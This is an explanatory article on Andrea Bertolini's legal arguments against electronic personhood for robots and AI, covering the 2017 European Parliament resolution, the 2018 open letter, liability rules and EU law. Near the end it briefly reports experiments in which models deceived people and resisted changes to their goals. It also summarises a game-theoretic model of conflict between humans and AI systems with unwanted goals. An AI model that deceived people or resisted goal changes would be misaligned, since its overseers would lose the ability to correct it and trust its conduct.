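# Andrea Bertolini's opposition to electronic personhood for robots and AI

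## The 2017 proposal for electronic persons and Bertolini's response

In 2017, the European Parliament suggested electronic personhood as a possible legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. A robot with this status would itself owe compensation for the damage it caused, which today a producer, owner or user must pay. The suggestion appears in one sub-paragraph, 59(f), of *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a 68-paragraph resolution in which the Parliament asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, for new legislation on robots. No EU law has adopted electronic personhood.

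Andrea Bertolini teaches private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, where he directs a research centre on the regulation of robotics and AI. He rejects the idea that machines should be recognised as persons because of what they are, and he thinks victims can be compensated without electronic personhood. He would still let lawmakers give particular classes of AI system a narrow legal personality like that of a corporation.

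Bertolini sets out this position in five texts. The earliest, *Robots as Products* (2013), concluded that robots are "objects and not subjects of law". In April 2017, seven weeks after Parliament's vote, he commented on the resolution in *The legal issues of robotics* (2017), published on the robotics news site Robohub. Parliament's legal affairs committee later commissioned two studies from him, both titled *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020 and 2025). *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* (2022), which he wrote with Francesca Episcopo, also a private-law scholar, covers the philosophy most fully.

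### Persons, things and liability

Private law distinguishes between subjects and objects. A legal subject, or legal person, can hold rights and duties, so it can own a house, owe money or sue its neighbour. A legal object is something over which subjects hold rights, such as the house. Human beings, whom lawyers call natural persons, are subjects from birth. Corporations and associations are subjects because the law makes them so. A company owns its property and is liable for its debts separately from its shareholders, but it cannot hold rights that require a human holder, such as those that come with marriage.

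Bertolini and Episcopo point out that holding rights is different from exercising them, since a child may own a flat but cannot sell it without an adult acting on the child's behalf. They also insist that an entity is either a subject, which can hold rights, or an object, which can only have rights held over it by others. A company may be a subject when it signs a lease and an object when somebody buys its shares, but in each transaction it is one or the other. On this view, the intermediate legal category that some scholars have suggested for robots has no technical meaning.

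The rules of civil liability determine who bears the cost of an accident. According to Bertolini and Episcopo, they serve to deter harmful conduct, compensate victims and punish wrongdoers. Different rules serve these aims in different proportions, and stricter rules are directed more at compensation. If a delivery robot knocks down a cyclist, fault-based liability, which every EU member state has in some form, requires the cyclist to show that somebody, such as the operator, negligently fell short of a required standard of behaviour and so caused the injury. Such a rule deters and punishes as well as compensating. Under strict liability, the cyclist has to prove only the injury and that the robot caused it, not that anyone was careless. The law designates who must pay, usually on the ground that they keep the dangerous thing or profit from it.

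A 1985 EU directive on product liability made producers pay for harm from defective products, meaning products less safe than one could reasonably expect. An injured person did not have to prove negligence, but did have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In 2020 Bertolini judged that the expense of proving this limited the directive in practice to simple products, to large losses such as those from pharmaceuticals, and to claimants who could afford to litigate. The EU replaced the directive in 2024. According to Bertolini, the new version explicitly covers software and helps claimants with rules on disclosure of evidence and presumptions of defect and causation, but still requires a defect.

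### What Parliament asked for

Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg, drafted the text for the committee as its rapporteur. Her *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* is dated 31 May 2016. The committee's final report followed in January 2017, and the full Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February.

Members of the European Parliament gave their reasons for the proposal in the resolution's preamble. They wrote that existing rules work where a robot's act can be traced to a specific human who could have foreseen and avoided the harm, but that a robot that learns from its own experience will behave in ways nobody foresaw. Parliament therefore concluded that the traditional rules "will not suffice" for robots that take autonomous decisions, because they would not identify the party who has to pay. Scholars call this alleged problem a responsibility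 gap. Members did not think the 1985 directive could close it, because they believed it covered only manufacturing defects and left the burden of proof on the injured person.

Paragraph 59 then asked the Commission, when it assessed the impact of a future law, to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions". Six items follow:

- compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, on the model of car insurance;
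- a compensation fund that would do more than cover uninsured damage;
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into such a fund or jointly insure;
- a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot;
- a public register linking each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had contributed and how far its liability for property damage went;
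- "in the long run", a specific legal status for robots.

Under the last item, paragraph 59(f), "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Electronic personality might also apply "where robots make autonomous decisions or otherwise interact with third parties independently". The text does not specify where the money for a robot to pay compensation would come from, though the funds in the preceding items are the obvious candidates.

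The resolution was not binding. Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself. It can request a proposal, which the Commission may decline if it gives reasons, as the law firm Dentons noted at the time. The request also did not go as far as paragraph 59(f). Members asked for a directive that followed the recommendations in an annex, whose passage on civil liability recommends compulsory insurance with a supplementary fund and does not mention electronic persons. Elsewhere in the resolution, Parliament stated that, at least for the present, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". Delvaux's draft had referred to electronic persons with specific rights and obligations, but the adopted text kept only the obligation to make good damage.

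### The open letter of 2018

Opponents organised a year later, while the Commission was preparing its first AI strategy. Nathalie Nevejans, who taught law at the University of Artois and sat on the ethics committee of France's national research centre, feared that the strategy might include legal personality for autonomous robots. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018), she asked colleagues to sign a letter against what she called a "drift". Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed by mid-April. RENFORCE Blog (2018), a legal blog at Utrecht University, reported 257 signatories on 8 June.

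The signatories called the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". Their complaint was partly technical. They thought the claim that nobody could establish liability for a self-learning machine rested on ideas from science fiction and, in words Gizmodo quoted, on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots".

The signatories considered and rejected three legal models for robot personhood. If a robot were a person in the way a human being is, it would hold human rights, including rights to dignity and to its own integrity, which the signatories believed would conflict with the human rights of people. If it were a person in the way a company is, natural persons would have to represent and direct it, as UP' Magazine reported, and a supposedly autonomous robot has no such people. The signatories also rejected the trust, an arrangement of English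 origin in which one person manages property for another's benefit, because it still needs a human trustee.

This kind of argument works only if its list of options is complete, and legislatures can invent new kinds of legal person when they want one. In 2020 Bertolini gave the example of the European Cooperative Society, which the EU created in 2003 for cooperatives working across borders. He also thought the worry about human rights was legitimate but easy to dispel, because a limited legal personality would carry no human rights if lawmakers made clear that machines are products. The objection about companies is harder to dismiss, since someone must either act for an electronic person or allow the software to act for itself.

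The letter had few opponents in the EU institutions. The Commission's expert group on liability found no need for electronic personality in 2019, and Parliament itself called legal personality for AI systems unnecessary in October 2020. In 2022, Bertolini and Episcopo wrote that electronic personality had failed to gain momentum and had no place in the EU's recent initiatives.

### How Bertolini read paragraph 59(f)

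Bertolini's assessment of the proposal depends on a distinction between two kinds of argument for making something a legal subject. An ontological argument is based on what the thing is. Human beings are persons in law because they are human, and someone making this kind of argument for robots would point to their autonomy, their ability to learn or perhaps their consciousness. A functional argument is based on consequences. The law grants companies personality, for example, because trade and investment are easier when a company can own assets and sign contracts in its own name. Bertolini and Episcopo observe that legal systems use both kinds of argument.

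The two justifications can lead to the same recommendation but have very different consequences. If a robot must pay for damage because it truly is a subject, it is hard to stop at the duty to pay, and rights that protect the robot's own interests must also be considered. If it pays because a separate fund is convenient, the law can grant only the powers that the arrangement needs.

Bertolini has given different answers over the years about which kind of argument Parliament had in mind. In April 2017, writing for Robohub, he was confident that the notion was "purely functional", a tool equivalent to corporate personality that would make some devices easier to register, insure and manage. He cited the item on the public register and paragraph 59(f), and together they do make electronic personhood look like an administrative device. He thought it would be most useful for AI without a body.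 In the same piece, he dismissed personhood in the ontological sense as lacking any reasonable technical, philosophical or legal basis.

By 2020 Bertolini was less sure what Parliament had meant by "electronic personhood". The term was new in European law, and he reasoned that a rational legislator normally uses a new term for a new thing, which might imply a special set of rights and duties for robots. But Italy had recently renamed parental authority "parental responsibility", largely for political reasons, and left its lawyers to argue about what, if anything, had changed. The resolution also listed no special rights or duties for robots, which suggested that Parliament had merely found another name for ordinary legal personality. Because the resolution was not binding, Bertolini thought its drafters' intentions mattered little, so he examined each interpretation on its merits instead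 of choosing between them.

In 2025 Bertolini was confident again, writing that Parliament had never meant to recognise anything about the nature of machines. He said it had proposed a "purely functional, technical-legal expedient", comparable to the personality of corporations. The open letter's radical criticism "seemed misplaced", in his view, because it treated the proposal as an ontological claim. He added that the critics included people who had once argued that autonomous machines could be responsible for their actions, and cited the philosopher Luciano Floridi.

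The wording of the resolution mostly favours this reading. Paragraph 59(f) comes at the end of a list of ways to pay victims, and the preamble describes robot autonomy as "purely technological". But according to another recital in the preamble, the autonomy of robots raises "the question of their nature", and under paragraph 59(f) robots would qualify as electronic persons based on their sophistication and independence, which are properties of the machine. A legislator with only practical aims would more naturally ask what the machine is for, who profits from it and whether its victims go unpaid, so the signatories had some reason for their suspicion. Bertolini's criticism of their letter answers the point about human rights but not the objections to the company and the trust, which are objections to functional models and have to be judged separately.

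Bertolini's own position changed much less than his reading of Parliament's proposal. He rejects the ontological case outright for every existing machine because none has strong autonomy, the power to choose its own ends. He leaves the functional case open, but he and Episcopo would accept it only for a specific class of applications with a technical legal need that personality meets better than the alternatives. They suggest software that trades on capital markets as a possible candidate, since registering each program as a person could define what it may do and identify who is behind it. In 2025, Bertolini held that strict liability and insurance are better tools for compensating accident victims, the purpose for which Parliament raised the idea, for any existing or reasonably foreseeable technology.

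## Why Bertolini says a machine's nature gives it no legal personality

Bertolini answers the ontological argument by saying that "autonomy" and "learning" each cover several abilities, and that existing machines lack the ones that would make something a subject.

### Strong and weak autonomy

Bertolini observed in 2013 that writers on robots use "autonomy" for three different things: the self-awareness that leads to free will, which he called strong autonomy; the ability to operate intelligently without supervision, which he called weak autonomy; and the ability to learn, which he treated separately.

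An entity has strong autonomy if it sets its own ends, and weak autonomy if it chooses only how to reach ends set by someone else. A robot vacuum cleaner works out its own route round the furniture and a driverless car picks the moment to overtake, but a person decided that the floor should be clean and that the car should go to the airport. On this view, even a sophisticated machine that gathered data, built up a picture of its surroundings and picked its own methods would still be carrying out someone else's task.

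In 2013 Bertolini accepted that a strongly autonomous robot would be a subject, equal to a human being from a philosophical standpoint. It could own property and compensate its victims, and it would fear punishment because it valued its own freedom. Lawmakers might give it fewer rights than people have, but he thought this could rightly count as discrimination.

Gutman, Rathgeber and Syed, whose work Bertolini draws on for the idea of autonomy, go further and argue that the idea of an artificial moral agent is contradictory. Somebody always makes the machine for a purpose, they say, and even a machine made for its own sake would have that status only because its maker chose it. Bertolini reports the argument but concedes that it might not convince everyone. It probably should not, because parents also decide to have children, sometimes for a purpose, and that does not make the children less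 free.

Bertolini's own case against strongly autonomous machines was practical. A machine more capable than people and free to choose between good and bad might choose ends that harmed them, and they could not stop it. If they programmed it so that it could never harm anyone, it would be a tool again, because they would have determined its behaviour. In 2020 he advised Parliament that the law should ban strongly autonomous machines if they ever became possible, because they would be "intrinsically dangerous".

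That is a reason not to build such a machine, but it does not settle the status of one that somebody has built anyway. Humans could also recognise the machine as a person without giving up control of it. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), existing law on balancing rights and on due process would let humans switch off an AI system that held rights.

### Control and awareness

By 2022 the argument was more formal. Bertolini and Episcopo start from a common view in moral philosophy, that people deserve praise or blame for an action only if they could control it and were aware of what they were bringing about. This awareness includes noticing that the situation raises a moral question. According to the article's statement of contributions, Episcopo was mainly responsible for this analysis and the sections on agency and legal capacity, and Bertolini for those on the grounds of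 legal subjectivity, liability and the functional case. They share equal credit for the conclusion.

They argue that machines have only weak autonomy and so fail the control condition. Even a machine that learns from its environment only searches for the most efficient way to do a task whose goal a human, most likely the programmer, has set. Machines fail the awareness condition because they do not understand the moral significance of what they do.

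Bertolini and Episcopo doubt that engineers can solve this by writing ethics into the software. People disagree about which principles to include, instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, and moral and legal norms have exceptions and conflicts that somebody must weigh case by case. These problems mostly affect hand-written rules. Developers now train language models largely on examples and feedback, and the models handle ambiguity and exceptions far better than hand-written rules did, though this doesn't establish whether they understand what they are weighing.

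According to the article, if machines are not agents, they are products, meaning artefacts that people design and make to serve identifiable human needs. Pizzetti (2025) finds in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* that EU law also currently treats even the most advanced AI systems as products.

But the conclusion needs another premise, because the two conditions identify who can deserve blame, and a being can hold rights without meeting them. A newborn baby cannot control its actions in the relevant sense and is aware of no moral question, yet the law makes it a person from birth. Bertolini and Episcopo can reply that human beings are persons because they are human. They also expressly limit their enquiry to whether a machine can answer for harm it causes, and within that limit the argument works. It does not deal with a machine that could suffer but could not choose its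 ends. Such a machine would fail the control condition but might still deserve the sort of protection that animals have.

### The responsibility gap

Control is central to this debate because Andreas Matthias argued in a 2004 article that learning machines create a responsibility gap. He claimed that when a machine changes its own operating rules during use, its makers lose control over it, and holding them liable becomes unjust. One of his examples is a Mars rover that records how it handled a type of ground and drives differently when it meets similar ground. Another is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting.

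Bertolini thinks Matthias exaggerates the loss of control. The rover is doing what its makers built it to do, and they would have tested it on every kind of ground they could find or imitate. The lift's designers can foresee that a conference might distort the traffic for a few days, and that somebody will occasionally need to override the program. More generally, he regards training a neural network as part of developing the product. A producer should not sell the machine until it has learned to work safely, just as nobody should give a blind person a half-trained guide dog. If the machine keeps learning after the sale, the producer chose to allow that. Bertolini and Episcopo add that if its learning never becomes predictable enough, the producer has a duty to keep it off the market.

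In 2020 Bertolini turned this into a general claim that one can always find a human who might be responsible. The designer could have designed the system differently. The user chose to use it in particular circumstances, and whoever benefits from using a thing should also bear the consequences. Somebody may have altered the system or taught it to do something dangerous, but even then the designer may be responsible for making it too easy to alter.

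His other argument is that the law often makes people pay for harm they did not control. An employer owes compensation for harm that an employee causes at work, even after taking every required precaution, because the employer profits from the work. Parents can owe compensation for what a child does, and Bertolini cites a 1976 decision in which Italy's Court of Cassation held that spending a holiday apart from the child did not excuse the parent. In contract law, a representative may choose among possible deals and sign one that binds the person represented. Bertolini reasons that employees, children and representatives are all more autonomous than any machine, and that the people who answer for them have less control over them than anyone has over a machine. He concludes that the law can therefore cope with a robot's autonomy too.

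The comparison shows that lawmakers can make people liable for things they do not control, but it is weaker evidence that existing law already does so for machines. An employer is usually liable only for an employee's wrongful act, and a machine cannot commit a wrong if it is not an agent. Someone hurt by a machine would need a different rule, such as the one for defective products or for dangerous things, and those rules have their own conditions.

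Bertolini also leaves part of Matthias's complaint unanswered. Matthias said that it would be unjust to make people answer for what they could not control. Bertolini replied that liability in private law merely shifts a cost from one person to another, and that the result need not match moral judgement. That is a good reason to deny that the law of compensation has a gap. But someone who thinks that a death requires blame as well as compensation may still find that nobody deserves the blame.

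Bertolini accepts that victims may struggle to prove who is responsible. In the 2020 study, he conceded that the liability framework may be "suboptimal" because litigation is complex and expensive. He also warned that proving what caused an injury would become ever harder, "if not impossible", partly because AI systems are opaque and several bodies of law overlap. His claim that there is always a responsible human is therefore a claim about legal theory. A victim who cannot prove which of five companies caused an accident may go unpaid even though one of them was responsible. Parliament was worried in 2017 partly because the rules would not identify who had to pay.

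### Can a sanction influence a machine?

Bertolini's remaining argument is that punishment cannot deter a machine. In 2020 Bertolini wrote that a machine has no intentions for a threat to shape, and that it does not fear punishment because it does not value its own existence. Disconnecting or destroying it would hurt only the people who own it or hold rights over it. In 2022 Bertolini and Episcopo added that a threat can influence only those who are aware of their own existence, have preferences, and can freely coordinate their actions to satisfy them.

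This argument seems to prove too much, because it would also apply to corporations. A corporation has no fear or awareness, yet courts and regulators fine corporations and expect them to behave better afterwards. Fines work because shareholders lose money and managers may lose their jobs, so they change what the company does. A fine on a robot would work in much the same way. Its owner would bear the cost, as Bertolini says, and could then repair the robot, supervise it or stop using it. Fining the robot may be pointless when a court could fine the owner directly, but that objection belongs with the functional arguments because it concerns the consequences of a rule, not the nature of machines.

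Deterrence also matters less under stricter liability rules, which are meant more to compensate victims. Bertolini's risk-management approach would place liability on whoever can best control and insure a risk, and leaves deterrence mainly to safety regulation. A robot with access to funds could compensate a victim even if it could not fear liability.

Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, who teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong, also challenge the factual premise in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They write about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems that are at least as capable as humans and can pursue long-term plans, and they assume that such systems' goals will differ from their owners'. They agree with Bertolini that punishment would not deter these systems, but for a different reason. An owner would want to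 switch off or reprogram a system with the wrong goals anyway, so the threat of a penalty would give the system no further reason to behave.

They model the conflict as a game in which humans and AI systems can each attack the other side or leave it alone. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

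Their remedy is to give the AI system something to lose. If it could make contracts, own property and sue for harm, it could expect a long series of profitable exchanges with people, which would end if it attacked them. Lawmakers could then attach duties to those rights, for example by withdrawing the rights of a system that used its wealth to become more dangerous to humans. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) similarly suggests that a stable legal status might encourage advanced systems to cooperate. This reasoning requires the system to have goals and to foresee what will help or hinder them, but it doesn't require consciousness.

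If this is right, Bertolini and Episcopo set too strict a condition for deterrence when they require awareness of one's own existence. But the result comes from a model with invented payoffs, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that some of their claims are sensitive to their assumptions. It also concerns systems powerful enough to threaten humanity, so it has little bearing on a delivery robot. Salib and Goldstein argue for rights entirely from consequences and use corporations as their precedent, which is the kind of argument Bertolini is willing to consider.

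### Agency without a mind, and rights for robots

In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that something can be a moral agent without having mental states, provided it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable and its actions have morally good or bad effects. Bertolini and Episcopo accept that a philosopher can construct such a theory but see no reason for the law to adopt it. They argue that robots and humans can fit the same definition and still differ in important ways, and that holding a machine responsible would not influence its conduct. They also describe Floridi and Sanders as equating moral responsibility with the power to cause moral effects. This overstates the 2004 proposal, which allowed for moral agents without free will, mental states or responsibility, so Floridi and Sanders could agree that no machine deserves blame.

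David Gunkel, author of *Robot Rights* (2018), focuses more on what people might owe robots. Bertolini and Episcopo cite him among writers who present robot rights as the next stage in a history of legal recognition. In that history, the law first recognised people it had once excluded, and later animals and rivers. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, describes this as a familiar pattern of argument, already used for corporations, fetuses and trees.

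Gunkel doubts that moral standing depends on an entity's properties, and looks instead at how people encounter and respond to it. Showing that machines lack strong autonomy therefore does not answer him. Bertolini and Episcopo respond by separating law from morality. They argue that even if people owed robots moral consideration, a legislature would still have to ask whether a legal status served the purposes of the law. This is a fair point about law, but it leaves Gunkel's moral argument unanswered.

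Fabio Fossa, who worked at the same school in Pisa as Bertolini, doubts that lawyers can separate the question of what robots are from the question of whether to grant them legal personality. In *Legal Fictions and the Essence of Robots*, Fossa (2018) examined Jack Balkin and Joanna Bryson, two scholars who favour judging legal personality for robots by its consequences. He found that both also rely on the view that robots are tools, although he admitted that he could not prove this view had shaped their recommendations. He also worried that the public might take a legal fiction about robots literally. One could similarly suspect that Bertolini's view of what robots are shapes his recommendations, since he first concludes that they are products and then asks whether personality would improve on the rules for products.

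### The dispute over an intermediate category

Bertolini claims that an entity either can hold rights or cannot, but some legal theorists accept a status in between. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, starts from the German legal concept of *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity. An entity with this capacity has rights and duties only under specific rules. German courts have applied the concept to the unborn and to companies still being formed, and other scholars have proposed it for AI systems as a status between person and object.

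Mocanu argues that partial capacity makes sense only if personality is not all-or-nothing. She builds on the legal philosopher Visa Kurki, who treats personhood as a bundle of separate elements, none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself. She prefers to describe it as a gradient, on which an entity's position depends on the kinds and purposes of its rights and duties.

Bertolini and Episcopo answer Kurki in a footnote, in a section written mainly by Episcopo. They agree that entities can have very different sets of rights and that only humans have the full set. But they describe these as differences in the extent of legal capacity, so any entity with some legal rights and duties of its own is already a legal subject.

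Much of the dispute between Bertolini and Mocanu is about terminology. If a law allowed an AI system to own a bank account and do nothing else, Bertolini would call the system a subject with a narrow capacity and Mocanu would place it low on her gradient of legal personhood, but the account would work the same way. Mocanu's discussion of animals even supports Bertolini's position. She notes that several European legal systems now declare that animals are not things, but have not put them in a new category and still treat them much like goods.

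The choice of theory may still affect where lawmakers begin. With partial capacity, they start with no rights and justify each one they add, whereas with full personality they must justify each one they withhold. Mocanu's starting point would suit Bertolini, since he wants any personality for machines to be narrow. In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor also think that theories of personhood have shaped the debate, but they give equal prominence to technology. They say optimism about AI encourages discussion of broad rights, while scepticism narrows it to limited ones.

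### Have AI agents changed the facts?

Bertolini and Episcopo qualify their factual claims with phrases such as "at this stage", and in 2020 Bertolini wrote that general AI was decades away. That forecast now looks doubtful. AI agents of 2025 and 2026 plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and Salib and Goldstein report that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind think AGI could arrive by about 2030. But becoming more capable is different from choosing one's own ends. An agent that spends a day writing software to a customer's order has a great deal of weak autonomy, but the customer set its goal. Salib and Goldstein also cite experiments in which models deceived people and resisted changes to their goals, and they expect training to produce systems with goals that nobody wanted. Such a goal fits neither of Bertolini's categories, since no human set it and the machine did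 not freely choose it. He could still reply that the developer chose the training method and should pay for the results. In 2013 Bertolini also suggested that a robot would count as strongly autonomous if it could develop rational explanations for its actions. That test holds up less well, because chatbots now produce plausible explanations on request without showing that they set their own ends. The remaining criterion is awareness, and Bertolini and Episcopo acknowledge that nobody is sure how to establish whether an entity is conscious.

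## Who would pay if the robot were a legal person

If a robot were a legal person, an accident victim could claim against it, but the robot could pay only with money that someone else had provided. Bertolini and Episcopo examine where this money would come from in the functional part of their 2022 article, and conclude that, for accidents, legal personality would mainly serve to cap liability.

### Where the money would come from

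A newly registered delivery robot owns nothing, so a human or a company has to supply its capital. Bertolini and Episcopo point out that this may be the same party that has to pay under existing product liability rules. A producer that puts €100,000 into each robot before selling it has paid for accidents in advance. If lawmakers required the owner to supply the money instead, the cost would move from producer to owner, but lawmakers could do that without making the robot a person.

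The robot might also charge a fee for its work and save the proceeds. Bertolini and Episcopo describe this as a tax on the user. Everyone who ordered a delivery would pay slightly more, and the extra money would cover occasional accidents. Producers already spread losses this way when they buy liability insurance and include the premium in the price. A no-fault fund could also spread losses by collecting contributions from users and paying victims regardless of who was to blame.

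The remaining effect of personhood would be to limit liability, because someone with a claim against the robot could normally reach only its own property, as with a company. Bertolini and Episcopo note that insurance or a simple cap on damages could have the same result. In its 2017 list, Parliament had proposed limited liability for those who paid into a fund in one item and electronic personhood in another.

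If a robot were a legal person, lawmakers would still have to decide when a victim is entitled to compensation. They could make the robot liable for all the harm it caused or only for harm due to a defect. If they kept the defect requirement, the victim would have to prove the same facts as before, but against a different defendant.

### An example with €500,000 of harm

The figures in this example are invented and are not Bertolini's. A delivery robot knocks down a cyclist and causes €500,000 of harm. The cyclist has proved everything the law requires, any insurer involved can pay, and there is nobody else to sue.

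| Who is liable | Cyclist receives | Cyclist's remaining loss | Who funds the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fully insured producer | €500,000 | €0 | Buyers of robots, through a price that includes the premium |
| A robot-person holding €100,000 | €100,000 | €400,000 | Whoever supplied the capital |
| A robot-person with full compulsory insurance | €500,000 | €0 | Whoever pays the premium |
| A robot-person that saved a €2 fee on 50,000 deliveries | €100,000 | €400,000 | Customers |
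| A producer with liability capped at €100,000 | €100,000 | €400,000 | The producer |

The cyclist recovers as much from the insured producer as from the insured robot. The robot holding €100,000 and the producer with a €100,000 cap each leave €400,000 unpaid. The shortfall comes from the robot's limited capital or the producer's cap, and legal personality alone adds no money to cover it.

The robot that saves its fees would also need time to build up enough money. After 10,000 deliveries it would have only €20,000, and it would need 250,000 deliveries to cover this one accident. If 100 robots instead paid the same fee into a shared fund and each made 50,000 deliveries, the fund would collect €10 million, enough for 20 accidents of this size. Electronic personhood would keep each robot's money separate, so without added insurance it would spread the risk less well than a fund.

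The result also depends on the cyclist having nobody else to sue. If the producer remained liable alongside the robot, the cyclist could collect €100,000 from the robot and claim the rest from the producer. Legal personality would reduce the cyclist's compensation only if the law also released the people behind the robot from liability. Paragraph 59(f) did not specify whether the robot's liability would replace theirs or add to it.

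### Would producers take less care?

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), through which employers, trade unions and other organisations advise the EU institutions, warned of moral hazard in its opinion on AI of 31 May 2017, fearing that producers would take less care if someone else bore the cost. EESC (2019) repeated the objection in a position paper, arguing that legal personality would "hollow out the preventive remedial effect of liability law".

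Suppose, for example, that a better sensor for the delivery robot costs €2,000 and cuts the chance of a €500,000 accident over the robot's lifetime from 1% to 0.5%. The sensor prevents €2,500 of harm on average, so a producer that had to pay for all the harm would fit it. If the producer could lose only the €100,000 it had put into the robot, the sensor would save it just €500 on average, and it would leave the sensor out.

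A statutory cap of €100,000 would have the same effect. Insurance can also weaken the incentive, because an insured producer does not pay for the accident directly and gains from the sensor only if the insurer charges less for safer robots. The EESC was therefore right about the danger, but it comes from limiting liability and can arise without legal personality. Bertolini observes in his 2020 study that companies already get the protection critics expect from electronic personhood by setting up separate limited-liability companies for new products such as robots.

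He also doubts that liability does much to make producers careful. He thinks reputation, competition and safety regulation often work better, and cites a 2012 study of general aviation by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok in support. It is unclear how far this evidence applies to delivery robots, since aircraft makers face unusually detailed safety rules and crashes attract a lot of attention.

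Even if Bertolini is right about deterrence, he has another reason to oppose a poorly funded robot-person. He argues in the same study that when victims are not compensated, the businesses that profit from a technology avoid part of its cost, which distorts competition.

### The Expert Group and the "electronic veil"

The Commission appointed the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in 2018, and one of its two formations reported on AI and other new digital technologies in November 2019. *The Expert Group’s Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Bertolini and Episcopo, 2021) summarises that report's main proposals. Operators of technologies that carried an increased risk of harm would be strictly liable, while users of less dangerous ones would be liable only if they failed to select, operate, monitor or maintain them properly. Producers would remain liable for defects,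 including those that arose after sale from changes under their control.

The group rejected legal personality for autonomous systems. It accepted that a legal person could in theory have duties and no rights, but noted that a person without assets cannot pay compensation. If a driverless car were liable in place of its operator, for example, somebody would have to buy insurance for the car or provide it with assets. If the insurance or assets were too small, victims would try to recover the rest from whoever benefited from the car. If they were large enough to match existing levels of compensation, making the car a legal person would be a formality.

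In the third key finding of his 2025 study, Bertolini wrongly says that the experts advising the Commission in 2019 proposed electronic personhood for AI. They rejected it, and he had criticised them for doing so in 2020 and again, with Episcopo, in 2021.

Bertolini criticised the group's prediction that the funds assigned to an electronic person would cap liability, and that claimants would try to get round the cap by suing the people behind the machine. The group called this "piercing the electronic veil". The phrase comes from company law, where a court pierces the corporate veil when it disregards a company's separate personality and makes the shareholders pay.

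Bertolini agrees that personality can cap liability, but he calls the group's objection "erroneous". He argues that people can abuse any legal rule, and that the law already has ways of dealing with owners who use companies to avoid liability. Courts can pierce the corporate veil, and lawmakers can require a company engaged in very risky activities to post a bond that covers its likely liabilities, take out insurance or pay into a compensation fund.

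He adds that the law already contains liability caps. A 1952 convention limits what aircraft operators owe for damage on the ground, and a 1960 convention limits the liability of nuclear operators. A draft EU regulation of 2020 would have capped liability for high-risk AI at €10 million for death or injury and €2 million for property damage. He thinks a cap sometimes makes a risk insurable and allows a useful technology to reach the public.

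This is a good answer to the claim that a liability cap rules out electronic personhood in every case, but it helps the cyclist less. Courts pierce the veil to deal with abuse, and a robot that holds the €100,000 the law requires may involve no abuse. *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, an American case that Bertolini quotes in support of veil piercing, illustrates the problem. A taxi had run down a pedestrian in New York, and its owner had allegedly divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. In 1966 the state's highest court rejected the claim against the owner as drafted, because carrying only the legal minimum was not fraud.

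Bonds, compulsory insurance and compensation funds would help the cyclist more, but they do so by providing money, and would work equally well if the producer were liable. The aviation and nuclear caps show that lawmakers sometimes let victims bear part of a very large loss, but not that a robot with little money is an acceptable defendant. Bertolini says that a cap should be proportionate to the risk, and that one leaving victims substantially undercompensated may be unconstitutional where fundamental rights are at stake. A cap that let a seriously injured cyclist recover only a fifth of the loss would probably fail his test.

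Bertolini's main complaint about the Expert Group is that it rejected legal personality for all digital technologies at once. He considers its driverless car an inappropriate example and would have preferred an AI advice service that several businesses modify and many clients use. He concedes, however, that Parliament's proposal could be criticised as "excessive and redundant", since producers and service providers already operate mostly through companies, and a company can own and run an AI system.

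### The risk-management approach

Bertolini prefers the risk-management approach for compensating accident victims, which gives them one party to sue. Strict liability falls on the party best placed to identify a risk, reduce it and manage its cost, usually through insurance. His 2020 study gives the example of a partly automated car that runs over a pedestrian on a crossing. The fault might lie with the driver, the owner, the producer, the internet provider, the operator of the smart road or a company that hired out the car. The pedestrian may sue the wrong one, and suing all of them is expensive. If the law designates one party in advance, that party pays the pedestrian and can then recover the money from whoever caused the accident.

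The designated party would depend on the type of application. Bertolini suggests the operator for drones, the owner or manufacturer for driverless cars, and the hospital or producer for diagnostic systems. He would leave the rules for industrial robots alone, because workers' insurance already pays promptly. Where insurers have too little data or too few customers to offer cover, he would consider a no-fault fund or a cap designed for that technology. A low cap would leave victims without full compensation here too. The designated party may also have to pay for an accident that someone else caused and then be unable to prove it. Bertolini accepts this because a business can insure itself and pass the cost on in its prices, while a victim without compensation bears the whole loss.

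In 2025 Bertolini proposed strict liability for high-risk AI systems, a category defined in the EU's AI Act of 2024. A single operator would be liable, meaning whoever controls the system and benefits economically from it. This departs somewhat from his position in 2021, when he and Episcopo called the Expert Group's distinction between high and low risk "highly questionable", partly because it created legal uncertainty. Using the AI Act's definition reduces the uncertainty, but the category includes systems as different as recruitment software and some medical devices, which fits poorly with his demand that each class of system be analysed separately.

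### EU law in December 2026

The EU has no general rule of strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped claimants under national fault-based rules obtain evidence and prove fault and causation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal because lawmakers could not agree. Of the four options Bertolini considered in his study that July, he thought it best to turn the proposal into a strict liability rule and acceptable to add a specific fault-based rule for high-risk AI. He advised against withdrawing the proposal or keeping it as drafted.

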